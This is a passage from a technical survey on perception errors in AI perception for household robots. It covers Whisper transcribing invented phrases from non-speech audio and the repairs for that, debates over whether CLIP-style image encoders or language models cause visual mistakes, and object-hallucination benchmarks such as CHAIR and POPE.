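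Barański and colleagues tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips without speech. They used noises, animals, machines and silence, and left out everything labeled as voice or music. Whisper wrote letters or digits for 40.3 percent of the clips. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth. The researchers trace phrases like "thanks for watching" to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data.

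Clip length mattered more than the type of sound. In a test with 200 recordings cut or extended to fixed lengths, Whisper produced text for 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of thirty-second clips. The same recording often produced different text at different lengths.

In their most relevant test for robots, they took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added noise before the speech, after it or both. With one-second additions, 0.3 percent of the transcripts contained a loop or a known stock phrase. The share rose to 11.9 percent with ten-second additions and 44.5 percent with thirty-second ones. A robot that keeps recording for half a minute after its owner stops talking therefore runs a much greater risk of getting invented text than one that stops promptly.

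The gap between 1.4 and 40.3 percent comes mainly from differences in the recordings. Nearly all of Koenecke and colleagues' segments contained speech. Zolkepli searched several public collections for clear failures of large-v3, either long loops or words where a voice detector found no speech. In GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and videos already cut to the spoken parts, 0.41 percent of clips had such a failure. In AudioSet, whose clips also come from YouTube but were not cut to the spoken parts, 54.7 percent did. A robot's open microphone is closer to AudioSet, so a developer who tests on cut speech will underestimate the problem.

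### Repairs and their cost

Developers can filter invented phrases out of Whisper's output. Barański and colleagues compiled a list of such phrases from their experiment and wrote a filter that deletes loops and listed phrases. On speech with added noises, the filter reduced the word error rate from 104.8 to 17.1 percent. (The rate can exceed 100 percent because Whisper may insert more words than the speaker said.) They also report that no inventions remained, but they counted only loops and listed phrases, which the filter deletes.

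The list leaves out "thank you" and "so" because people really say them, but "thank you" is the most common invention. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, built their own version of the filter from a smaller set of clips and found little benefit. On UrbanSound8K, the share of clips with text in the output fell only from 76.08 to 75.41 percent. A longer list would catch more invented phrases but also delete more real speech. Zolkepli's list of 40,891 phrases exactly matched 53.6 percent of large-v3's outputs on audio without speech, but also roughly a fifth of the outputs on clips with speech.

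Wang and colleagues changed the model itself. Each of the decoder's 32 layers has 20 attention heads, units that combine information from earlier tokens in different ways. The researchers switched off one numbered head at a time, in every layer at once, and measured the effect on UrbanSound8K. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together, which removes 96 of the 640 heads, cut the share of clips with output from 99.97 to 24.10 percent. They conclude that these three account for over 75 percent of the inventions. But the heads don't contribute independently. Switching off 1 and 11 together helped less than switching off 1 alone, and adding a fourth head to the three made the result worse.

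They then turned the heads back on and retrained only those three, using 105 hours of speechless audio with empty transcripts. After five passes through the data, the share was 15.51 percent, and the word error rate on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, rose by less than 0.1 points. When they retrained the whole decoder in the same way, the model no longer transcribed anything, so it invented no text but had a word error rate of 100 percent.

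Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's projection method leaves the weights alone and edits the decoder's internal vectors while it runs. They collected these vectors from speechless clips that produced text and from others that stayed empty, and computed the directions in which the two groups differed most. For large-v3, they used four directions in layer 28. If the rows of a matrix B hold these directions, each internal vector h becomes

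h′ = h − α (h Bᵀ) B

With α = 1, this removes everything in h that lies along the four directions. The edit raises the no-speech probability, so Whisper's built-in filter rejects more clips. The always-on version applies the edit to every clip. The gated version first runs Whisper normally, then decodes again with the edit only if the no-speech probability is at least 0.05.

The table compares these changes to large-v3 on UrbanSound8K. The starting rates differ because Wang and colleagues count any output, while Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala count only the output that remains after the no-speech filter. The last column gives the word error rate on the easier part of LibriSpeech, where the two teams' starting values also differ.

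| Repair | Source | Clips with text | Word error rate on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads switched off | Wang and colleagues | 99.97% → 24.10% | 2.12% → 3.57% |
| Three heads retrained | Wang and colleagues | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
| Whole decoder retrained | Wang and colleagues | 99.97% → 0.01% | 2.12% → 100% |
| Gated projection | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% |
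| Always-on projection | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 76.08% → 0.87% | 4.06% → 12.95% |

Projection gives the lowest rates of the usable repairs, but it discards some real speech. On the same LibriSpeech recordings, the always-on version rejected 10.5 percent of the utterances as silence, and the gated version rejected 2.86 percent. A household robot would carry on moving if the lost utterance were "stop". Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest flagging doubtful segments for another check instead of deleting them, which the robot could do by asking its owner to repeat the command.

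By comparison, retraining the heads seems to barely reduce accuracy on LibriSpeech, but that test may be too easy. Its readers speak clearly and rarely say the phrases Whisper tends to invent, such as "thanks for watching." Zolkepli fine-tuned large-v3 on a mixture of ordinary speech and clips without speech, then tested whether it could still transcribe commonly invented phrases when a synthetic voice spoke them. The original model recovered 69.8 percent of these phrases. The fine-tuned versions that kept their LibriSpeech accuracy recovered between 51 and 60 percent. Nobody has published the same test for Wang and colleagues' model, so how well it transcribes short real phrases is unknown.

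To fix this, Zolkepli added 22,845 synthetic recordings of the invented phrases, with correct transcripts, to the training data. The data then included examples where the model should write "thank you for watching" as well as examples where it should leave the phrase out. In 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in these recordings, adding them reduced text on real voice-free audio in 31 pairs and improved phrase recovery in 32. The best version wrote words for 47.8 percent of voice-free clips, down from 99.9 percent, and recovered 82.7 percent of the spoken phrases. It also became worse at other languages, and its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 0.305 to 0.398. The test phrases came from the same speech synthesizers as the training phrases, so part of the gain may come from training on those voices.

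A voice activity detector is a separate small model that removes stretches without speech before the audio reaches Whisper. It prevents invented text about as well as projection does, and it harms the transcription of real speech much less. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested the detector in WhisperX, a transcription package. Averaged over three sets of noises, WhisperX produced text for 5.24 percent of clips, compared with 4.09 percent for gated projection and 47.2 percent for unmodified Whisper. WhisperX rejected no LibriSpeech utterances, and its word error rate was 2.67 percent. In Barański and colleagues' test with noise around speech, the Silero detector lowered the error rate from 104.8 to 8.0 percent, and adding the phrase filter lowered it to 6.5 percent.

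Detectors also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of only 61 percent for Silero on ESC-50, a varied collection of environmental sounds. These results still support using a detector as a robot's first defense and applying the phrase filter only to segments that probably contain no speech. Retraining is more attractive when the developer can't control what audio reaches the model.

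### Alarms, breaking glass and other sounds

If a glass shatters behind the robot, the correct transcript is empty. A planner that receives only transcripts gets no information about the accident, however accurate Whisper is. The transcripts also leave out who was speaking, from which direction and in what tone, although some speech models work without a transcript and can pass these cues on.

Whisper sometimes transcribes a non-speech sound as words related to it. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report that it transcribed a barking dog as "dog, dog, dog, dog" and a car horn as "the train is coming up". "Meow" is among the common outputs in Barański and colleagues' experiment. In these cases, the encoder's vectors evidently contained information about the source, but the decoder could only express it as words that someone had said, so the planner can't tell a bark from a person saying "dog".

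Audio tagging handles such sounds directly. A tagger is a classifier that computes a score for each category on a fixed list, usually from a spectrogram. AudioSet, a common source of training data, consists of ten-second clips labeled with 527 categories, including speech, music and environmental sounds. Sounds overlap, so taggers usually score each category separately, much as SigLIP scores each phrase, and several categories or none can pass the threshold. The planner receives a written observation such as "glass breaking, 0.81". A tag for a ten-second clip doesn't show when the glass broke, or whether a shout came first.

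False reports of rare sounds are hard to avoid. A tagger that checks every ten-second stretch makes 8,640 decisions a day. If it wrongly reports breaking glass in one stretch out of a thousand, the robot gets about nine false reports a day. In a home where a glass breaks once a month, that is roughly 260 false reports for each real one. A higher threshold reduces false reports but also makes the tagger more likely to miss the real accident. Accuracy on a test set where every category is common would not reveal the problem.

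CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining) applies CLIP's method to sound, with an audio encoder in place of the image encoder. An engineer can describe new sounds in words, such as "a smoke alarm in another room", without collecting recordings of them. Like CLIP, CLAP works poorly when the list of descriptions is incomplete. If the candidates are "glass breaking", "a dog barking" and "a running tap", a softmax assigns one of those labels even to a dropped spoon or a quiet room. Requiring a minimum similarity helps, but the engineer has to set that threshold with recordings from the robot's own surroundings, including many in which nothing happens.

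Audio language models connect an audio encoder to a language model and describe sounds in sentences or answer questions about them. They don't need a list of labels, but they can report things that are absent. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's model, measured how often these and other recent speech recognizers transcribe speech from clips of noise. The rate was 35.5 percent for a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio and 25.2 percent for both the newer Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR. It was 4.5 percent for the researchers' own model, which they trained to estimate how uncertain the signal is. They assembled the noise clips themselves, so these rates are not comparable with Whisper's on other sets.

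Those rates count only invented speech, and a model that rarely invents words may still report a smoke alarm that didn't sound. To measure that kind of error, a tester asks about absent sounds as well as present ones, because a model that always answers yes would get every question about a present sound right. The wording of the questions also matters. "What is the dog doing?" presupposes a dog, while "Is there a dog?" lets the model answer no. A planner that asks its audio model leading questions like the first can add something that isn't there to its own observations.

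## The view that image encoders lose the detail

Whisper's worst errors add words to the planner's input. An image encoder can fail in the opposite way, by giving two different scenes nearly the same vectors. Some researchers hold that this explains many visual mistakes in vision-language models, because a planner cannot recover what the encoder never recorded. Suppose the encoder E produces the same vectors for a mug with its handle on the left, s₁, and on the right, s₂. With the same goal and history,

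E(s₁) = E(s₂) implies π(g, h, E(s₁)) = π(g, h, E(s₂))

The planner acts identically in both scenes, so if the scenes require different grasps, at least one grasp is wrong. A larger language model may guess better, but it can't distinguish the scenes. This is a case of the data processing inequality from information theory, which holds that the output of a processing step can't carry more information about the world than its input does.

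The argument is strongest when developers freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged while they train the connector and the language model. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla describe this as typical. When developers train all the parts together, as Alibaba did for Qwen2.5-VL, training can still adjust the encoder to keep more detail in response to wrong answers.

### Image pairs that CLIP embeds alike

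The argument in its current form goes back to *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), in which Tong and colleagues searched two public image collections for pairs of pictures that look different but have similar CLIP vectors. They judged visual difference with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. They called two pictures a CLIP-blind pair if their cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2.

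The researchers built the MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns) benchmark from 150 pairs of pictures and 300 two-option questions about the visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so random guessing scores 25 percent. A model that gives the same answer for both pictures gets no credit for that pair, so it can score below chance.

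Four human participants answered 95.7 percent of the individual questions correctly, so they got at least 91 percent of the pairs right. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's strongest model, got 38.7 percent of the pairs right. LLaVA-1.5, an improved version of LLaVA that also uses CLIP, got 24.7 percent.

Tong and colleagues then changed the format of the questions. GPT-4V scored 40.3 percent with the options in reverse order and 37.3 percent with numbers in place of letters. They took the similar scores as a sign that the fault was in the vision encoder. But the test only rules out a problem with the answer format. A language model that failed to use a detail in its visual tokens would also score about the same in every format.

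They also tested CLIP-style models without a language model. GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, including direction, counting, color and viewpoint, and the researchers assembled 15 image pairs for each pattern. For each pair, a model had to match the two images to two short descriptions. OpenAI's large CLIP model got 19.3 percent of the 135 pairs right, a model with 5 billion parameters got 33.3 percent, and the best model got 39.3 percent. The researchers concluded that more data and larger models helped with only two patterns, color and the state of an object.

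The overall result is better supported than the claims about individual patterns. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) reran the 135-pair test on two versions of OpenAI's CLIP, which scored 12.59 and 17.78 percent. It also warns against interpreting scores on single patterns, because each pattern has only 15 pairs and one pair changes the score by 6.67 points. In the original results, OpenAI's CLIP scored 53.3 percent on color at one resolution and 20.0 percent at a higher one, a difference of five pairs.

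Vision-language models tended to do poorly on the same patterns as CLIP. Across the nine patterns, CLIP's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with those of LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 with those of InstructBLIP, both built on CLIP-style encoders. They also had a correlation of 0.72 with those of Google's Gemini, whose encoder is not public. Gemini may have had a similar encoder, or some patterns may be harder for any model. Nine data points are too few to tell which explanation is right.

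### Adding a second encoder

If CLIP's vectors lack a detail, vectors from an encoder that recorded it should help. Tong and colleagues tested this by mixing the two encoders' features in LLaVA:

z = α z_CLIP + (1 − α) z_DINOv2

LLaVA scored 5.5 percent on MMVP with CLIP alone, 18.7 percent with a mix that was three-quarters DINOv2, and 13.4 percent with DINOv2 alone. Across the same three setups, its score for following instructions fell from 81.8 to 75.8 to 68.5. Alternating visual tokens from the two encoders, instead of adding them together, avoided this loss, with scores of 16.7 percent on MMVP and 82.8 on following instructions.

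These MMVP scores are all below chance, so they show that LLaVA's answers varied more between the two pictures, but not that it reliably recognized the difference. The same method raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 24.7 to 31.3 percent (from 37 pairs to 47), but it used twice as many visual tokens. The model's score for reading text in photographs fell from 61.3 to 58.7.

The test also favors DINOv2, because every pair was chosen to be one that DINOv2 tells apart. A fairer check used MAE, a vision-only encoder that was not used to choose the pairs. LLaVA-1.5 scored 27.3 percent with MAE, close to the 28.0 percent it scored with DINOv2 at the same resolution. This suggests that vision-only encoders help somewhat, though the gain from MAE was only four pairs.

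### Scores of newer models

Recent models do much better on MMVP, but the available figure for a leading model comes from a third-party tracker. Wizwand's *vision understanding* page lists GPT-5 at 86.33 percent. This is probably the share of questions rather than pairs, because 259 correct answers out of 300 gives that percentage, and no whole number of the 150 pairs does. The 41 wrong answers would fall in 21 to 41 pairs. The original rule counts a pair only if both answers are correct, so GPT-5 would score between 72.7 and 86.0 percent, about twice GPT-4V's score but still below the human level.

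That improvement doesn't show whether encoders or language models got better, since OpenAI hasn't described GPT-5's encoder. The questions have also been public since 2024 and may have been in the training data. Wizwand's *Vision-Centric Evaluation on MMVP* lists results from December 2025 in which a baseline model scored 27.36 with CLIP and 63.52 with another encoder. If the rest of the model stayed the same, the choice of encoder explains much of the progress.

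Newer tests still find weaknesses. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored between 66 and 84 percent on three groups of tasks, compared with 35 to 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores, too, measure whole models, so they don't separate the encoder's errors from the language model's.

### Why matching captions can miss which object is blue

CLIP's encoders can often tell a picture's caption from the others in its batch without recording how the words relate. Take the captions "blue mug, clear glass" and "clear mug, blue glass". A text encoder could represent either one by adding up vectors for its words and scaling the sum to length one:

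y ∝ v(blue) + v(mug) + v(clear) + v(glass)

Word order doesn't affect the sum, so both captions get the same vector. Any picture then has the same cosine similarity with both, and a softmax over the two gives each a probability of 0.5. The vector records that something is blue but not which object is blue. Linking a property to the right object is called attribute binding. An encoder that ignores word order treats a caption as a "bag of words".

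This shortcut barely raises the training loss. If the swapped caption occurs once among CLIP's 400 million training pairs, it lands in the same random batch of 32,768 as a picture of the blue mug about once in 12,000 passes through the data. When it does, the tie adds about log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the loss in each direction, or about 0.00006 when averaged over all passes. Near-matches are more common than exact swaps, but random batches still provide little training signal for binding.

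Encoders probably handle direction and number poorly for a related reason. The caption "My dog at the beach" fits the picture whichever way the dog faces, and few captions say how many mugs are in a photograph. An encoder can therefore match most pictures to their captions without representing either detail. Training an encoder to write captions may work better, because predicting the next word makes word order matter. Tong and colleagues cite earlier work that proposed this as a way to improve binding, and SigLIP 2 now combines caption writing with its matching loss.

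Winoground (Thrush and colleagues, 2022) tests for these failures with pairs of images whose captions use the same words in a different order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2022) tested changes to word order, attributes and relations and found that CLIP-style models often behave like bags of words. Hsieh and colleagues (2023) showed that a model could pass some of these tests without the picture, because the wrong captions were implausible or badly written, so they built SugarCrepe with more natural ones. The original scores on these tests are for encoders from 2023 or earlier, so they don't establish how well SigLIP 2 or Meta's Perception Encoder binds attributes.

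*Unveiling Glitches* (Ranjan, Wen and Bhat, 2024) gives an example from ordinary photographs in which CLIP preferred a caption about a girl in an orange shirt to one about a man in orange boots, although the boots, not the shirt, were orange. Ranjan, Wen and Bhat identified 14 kinds of error by inspecting such cases, but this method doesn't show how common each kind is.

A binding error in CLIP can come from either of its encoders. If the image encoder recorded that the boots were orange but the text encoder ignored word order, a vision-language model built on CLIP wouldn't inherit the error, because it keeps only CLIP's image encoder and processes the words with its own language model. So CLIP's poor scores on compositional tests are weaker evidence than they may seem that visual tokens lose detail.

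### Changing only the encoder

A more direct test is to swap the encoder and keep everything else the same. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla did this in March 2026 with the language model Vicuna-7B and encoders that had learned ImageNet's categories.

One experiment replaced ViT-B, a standard transformer encoder with 87 million parameters, with VMamba-S, which has 50 million. A transformer compares all patches with one another, while VMamba scans the grid of patches in several directions. The average score for answering questions about pictures rose from 57.17 to 62.39, and the score for locating objects rose from 13.92 to 39.17. The choice of encoder can therefore have a large effect on a vision-language model's accuracy. Neither encoder learned from captions, however, so the result doesn't show that contrastive training causes encoders to lose detail.

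A low score after an encoder swap doesn't always mean the encoder lost the information, because results can also depend on how the encoder and language model fit together. Among encoders further trained to detect objects, ViTDet-B scored 43.74 for locating objects, while the larger ViTDet-L scored only 13.05. The researchers call such drops localization collapse and found that adjusting the input's shape or the connector could repair some of them.

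Yang and colleagues compared 70 encoders in October 2026. With the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the encoders' average scores over 11 benchmarks ranged from 26.94 to 54.97. The table shows five of these combinations.

| Encoder | Average of 11 benchmarks | Reading text in photographs | Judging whether an object is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 43.08 | 10.77 | 89.85 |
| CLIP ViT-L, 224 pixels | 49.76 | 32.56 | 89.18 |
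| SigLIP 2 So400m, 256 pixels | 51.40 | 37.83 | 91.60 |
| SigLIP 2 So400m, 384 pixels | 53.12 | 45.26 | 91.58 |
| SigLIP 2 So400m, 512 pixels | 54.97 | 47.79 | 84.91 |

DINOv2, which supplied the missing details on MMVP, does worse than CLIP here. The two are about equal at judging whether an object is present, but CLIP is far better for reading text, probably in part because captions often repeat words visible in the picture, so training on them teaches CLIP to record those words. Each encoder loses different details, and Tong and colleagues built MMVP from image pairs that CLIP confuses and DINOv2 doesn't, so the test can't rank the two in general.

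### Input resolution

Some detail disappears before the encoder runs. Suppose the robot's camera takes a picture 1,920 pixels wide in which a distant mug is 60 pixels across. Software that shrinks the picture to 224 pixels wide leaves the mug 7 pixels across, half the width of one of CLIP's 14-pixel patches. A crack in the mug may vanish, and no later step can restore it from the smaller picture.

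Higher resolution helps most with small things such as letters. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, raising SigLIP 2's input from 256 to 512 pixels improved text reading by about 10 points. It also quadrupled the number of patches, which makes the language model's input longer, so processing it needs more compute. But the score for judging whether objects are present fell by almost 7 points at the highest resolution.

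Higher resolution also helps little if the encoder wasn't trained to record the detail. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla's encoders scored about 12 on reading text without a separate text recognizer, whether the input was 224 pixels wide or more than 1,000. The direction a dog is facing is usually visible at both 224 and 336 pixels, and LLaVA's score on MMVP, which tests such details, rose only from 5.5 to 6.0 percent when Tong and colleagues increased the resolution from 224 to 336.

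### Similar pooled vectors can hide different patches

The image pairs in MMVP were chosen because their pooled CLIP vectors were similar. LLaVA receives the patch embeddings instead, which may contain details that pooling removes. For example, a simple average of the patch embeddings could be almost the same for a picture with a dog's head on the left and for its mirror image, but the sequence of embeddings would still differ because the head is in a different place in the grid.

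Yang and colleagues found signs that pooling discards useful information held in the patches. Their measure of how well an encoder suits a language model had a rank correlation of 0.78 with actual performance when it compared images by pooled vectors, and 0.85 when it compared them patch by patch.

Even the pooled vectors in a CLIP-blind pair aren't identical. Two vectors of length one with a cosine of 0.95 are √(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32 apart. In the earlier kitchen example, a difference of 0.02 between cosines was enough to favor "glass" over "mug". A connector or language model could learn to amplify a small but consistent difference. The argument that the planner must act identically holds strictly only when the vectors are equal.

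Yang and colleagues also report a low score that clearly didn't come from missing information. With one frozen SigLIP 2 encoder at 512 pixels, the model built on Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 45.45 on reading text, while the one built on Qwen3-1.7B scored 12.06. The encoder gave both models the same vectors for each picture, so the text must have been recoverable. Qwen3-1.7B could also learn to read text from visual tokens, since it scored 45.17 with the 384-pixel version of the encoder. Its training with the 512-pixel version probably failed. A researcher who had tried only that combination might have concluded that the encoder couldn't record text.

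Encoder swaps show that the choice of encoder matters, but not which facts a particular encoder lost. To establish that CLIP lost which way a dog was facing, a researcher would have to search the patch embeddings for that information with a probe. Some researchers who ran such tests found the supposedly missing details in the embeddings.

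## The view that language models fail to use what the encoder recorded

A vision-language model can answer wrongly even when its visual tokens contain the answer. Researchers who stress this accept that CLIP gives some different pictures nearly identical vectors, but they attribute most everyday errors to the language model, which may answer from patterns it learned from text. If they are right, a better image encoder won't do much to stop a robot from calling the blue mug white.

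### Reading the answer from the encoder's vectors

The most direct test of this view is to examine the encoder without the language model. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that models often failed to tell whether two circles overlapped unless there was plenty of space between them. The researchers then trained linear probes on the encoders of two small open models and found enough information there to solve the tasks.

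*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with their own encoders on six visual tasks, such as judging depth or finding the point in one picture that matches a marked point in another. The models chose among lettered options and scored close to chance, far below what the researchers got by reading the encoders' vectors directly. The models' choices also resembled those of models given no picture.

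Probes at every layer of the language model were about as accurate as the encoder itself, so fading information did not explain the failure. Tuning the prompt helped only somewhat. Fu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was the language model's ability to interpret the visual vectors. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), however, found that information useful for dividing a picture into objects grew through the first two-thirds of the language model and then dropped steeply, so some detail may disappear shortly before the model answers.

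Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, measured where the loss occurs. They trained linear probes on the averaged vectors from the encoder, the connector and the language model's output, and compared the probes with the model's written answers. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5 7B, in percent.

| Task | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Output probe | Written answer | Chance |
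|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects (Pascal VOC) | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 | 6.6 |
| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 6.6 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 25 |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 25 |

Information about dog breeds reached the language model, but almost none of it appeared in the output. The researchers blame the training data, since only 0.17 percent of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds. A larger language model helped in part. The newer LLaVA-NeXT named 31.0 percent of the breeds correctly with 7 billion parameters and 49.4 percent with 34 billion, while a probe on its encoder stayed at about 90 percent accuracy.

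In the last row, by contrast, LLaVA's written answers were more accurate than the encoder probe. Chandhok and colleagues take this row as evidence that the encoder loses spatial detail. But a text-only language model scored 25.6 percent on the same questions, so LLaVA must have got the extra accuracy from the picture. The encoder's vectors therefore contained more information about position than the probe found, probably because the probe read only averaged patches.

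*VLMs Need Words* (2026) proposes that a language model might fail to use detail it receives because it turns what is in the picture into a word and then works with the word. Models did much better on things that have names than on things that don't, although probes found enough detail for both. When the researchers taught a model made-up names for unfamiliar shapes, much of the gap closed. If the hypothesis is right, a household robot might fail to tell one white mug from another by a chip, because it has a word for a mug but not for that particular chip.

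### How many errors come from unused evidence

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how many errors occur because the model's vectors lack the evidence and how many occur because the model fails to use evidence the vectors contain. They tested LLaVA-1.6-7B, which uses CLIP, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has its own encoder, on questions about 6,074 photographs averaging more than 17 objects each. Each question asked for the color, material or shape of one object and listed the possible answers.

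Their probe, VELens, reads the visual tokens inside the language model. These tokens come before the question, and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so their vectors contain nothing from the question. At every layer, the probe passes each vector through the step that normally chooses the next word, which ranks the whole vocabulary. If the question is about the color of a yellow car, the score of a visual token at that layer is

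s = (words for other colors ranked below "yellow") / (all words for other colors)

The probe averages s over the tokens inside the car's outline, and a logistic regression combines the averages from all layers into a yes or no. A second probe checks whether the model locates the car. The evidence counts as present only if both probes give a positive result. The best pairing had an ROC-AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. ROC-AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

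The probe found the evidence in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's. Because the probe itself makes mistakes, the researchers also derived limits for the true share, μ. Let H stand for an error by the model, and let M be 1 if the probe finds evidence for the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. X is the original input, X₋ has noise over the object, and X₊ has blurred surroundings that make the object stand out. Then

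1 − P(M(X) = 0 | H) / P(M(X₋) = 0 | H) ≤ μ ≤ P(M(X) = 1 | H) / P(M(X₊) = 1 | H)

The lower limit comes from the errors in which the probe finds nothing. These include every error with truly missing evidence that the probe recognizes as such, so

P(M(X) = 0 | H) ≥ (1 − μ) · P(M(X) = 0 | H, evidence missing)

Nobody can measure the last factor, because nobody knows which errors have missing evidence. The researchers assume that it is at least P(M(X₋) = 0 | H), the rate at which the probe finds nothing after they add noise. Substituting that rate and rearranging gives the lower limit. The upper limit requires a matching assumption about X₊.

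For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6 percent of errors. The published lower limit of 77.5 percent implies that the probe found nothing in about 69 percent of errors after the researchers added noise, since 1 − 0.156/0.69 ≈ 0.77. Qwen's lower limit is 61.0 percent.

The assumption could fail if the probe relies on associations. A patch with the outline of a fire engine may push "red" up the ranking even if the encoder lost the color, because the language model's layers have learned that fire engines are red. The probe would then indicate evidence that isn't there. For LLaVA, the conclusion that most errors involve unused evidence holds if the probe detects at least 31 percent of the cases with missing evidence (0.156/0.5). The conclusion is less secure for Qwen, because the probe would have to detect at least 60 percent of those cases.

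Two details of the method may also inflate the estimates. The probe tests only whether the true color has enough support, even if the color the model named has more. A true color that always ranks second among the 11 still gets an s of about 0.9. The answer key is also rough. It files "off white" under gray and "octagonal" under triangular, so calling an off-white wall white counts as an error.

Veikherman and colleagues then tested whether they could make the model use the evidence. At every layer, they multiplied the attention from the question to the visual tokens inside the object's outline by about 7.4, then rescaled to keep the total the same. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12 percent of the others, but it also made 4.74 percent of the correct answers wrong. The higher correction rate where the probe had found evidence supports the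 diagnosis. However, about three-quarters of those errors remained, so insufficient attention to the object can't be the whole explanation.

Their method requires someone to mark the object beforehand. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) avoids this by highlighting the regions that the model's deeper layers attend to. This required no training and improved accuracy in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families.

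### Blurring the evidence

Removing a detail is another way to test whether a model uses it. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) tested six open models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on three sets of visual questions. Zhang used a detector to locate the object each question referred to, blurred that object, and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. The probabilities barely changed for 40 to 97 percent of the questions, depending on the model and the question set.

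Zhang trained a probe on each model's encoder to tell the blurred pictures from the clean ones. On 83 questions where the output changed little, the probes were right 72 to 79 percent of the time, while the models' top answers changed in only 2 to 11 percent of cases. Zhang concludes that the encoder records the change but the language model doesn't pass it on.

However, an unchanged answer isn't always a fault. A blurred mug is still a mug, so "yes" remains the right answer to "Is there a mug?" The probe can succeed by detecting the loss of sharpness, without any information about the mug. Insensitive answers also aren't always less accurate. In Zhang's results for Qwen3-VL-8B, on questions about whether an object is present, the least sensitive fifth of answers had an error rate of 10.5 percent and the most sensitive fifth had no errors. On MMVP, the error rate was 15.0 percent for the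 least sensitive fifth and 25.0 percent for the most sensitive.

### When a language model fills gaps

A language model's prior knowledge can also make up for weak visual features. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (June 2025), Takishita, Gala and colleagues studied this with LLaVA-1.5, BakLLaVA and TinyLLaVA, which all use CLIP. They marked 2,840 body parts, such as a cat's ear, in 567 photographs and checked how high each part's name ranked when they passed the visual tokens through the language model's word-choosing step.

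They then blocked attention between the part's patches and the rest of the picture. Blocking it only in the language model made little difference, because CLIP had already combined the ear with its surroundings. Blocking it in both networks made most parts hard to identify. When they blocked it only in CLIP, the language model compensated for most of the loss in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA and somewhat less of it in the smaller models.

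This is consistent with the argument that a planner can't recover what the encoder never recorded. The block stopped CLIP from combining patches, but the other patches still contained the cat, and the language model could use them to identify the ear. The experiment didn't include cats with a missing ear, so the model might also report an ear that isn't there.

### Why absent objects appear in descriptions

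The same kind of guess can produce a phantom object. Suppose a vision-language model has written "On the table are a plate, a knife and a". In the captions it learned from, "fork" often came next. The picture shows no fork, but the model has to weigh that evidence against its expectation. In terms of probability,

odds of a fork after looking = odds before looking × strength of the visual evidence

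If, to use invented numbers, a table with a plate and a knife also has a fork four times out of five, the odds of a fork before looking are 4 to 1. If the visual evidence favors "no fork" by a factor of 3, the odds fall to 4 to 3, or a probability of 57 percent, and the model may still report a fork. A toothbrush might start at odds of 1 to 20. Equally strong evidence against it lowers the odds to 1 to 60, and the model leaves it out. A real model doesn't calculate the prior odds and the visual evidence separately. Still, the example shows why a model is most likely to report an absent object when that object usually occurs with others in the image.

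We can't tell from the false fork which component is at fault. The encoder may have recorded the tabletop poorly, or the language model may have given too little weight to good evidence.

Researchers measure phantom objects in two main ways. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced CHAIR, which checks a free description against a list of the objects in the picture:

CHAIRᵢ = phantom objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

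CHAIRₛ = sentences with a phantom object / all sentences

If a model writes "A glass and a mug are on the table. A fork lies beside them," and there is no fork, CHAIRᵢ is one in four and CHAIRₛ is one in two. CHAIR doesn't count objects the model leaves out, so a model can lower its score by mentioning fewer objects. Longer descriptions usually score worse. In *One Token, Two Fates* (2026), the older open model Shikra scored 16.7 percent on 64-token descriptions and 33.4 percent on 128-token ones, even with the paper's correction method.

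POPE, from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), avoids the problem of length by asking yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" *ESC* (2026) describes three lists of absent objects: a random one, one of the most common objects in the whole collection, and an "adversarial" one of the objects that most often accompany those in the picture. The adversarial list directly tests whether a model reports a missing fork when it sees a plate. Each list has 3,000 questions, about half of them on absent objects, so a model that always says yes scores only about 50 percent.

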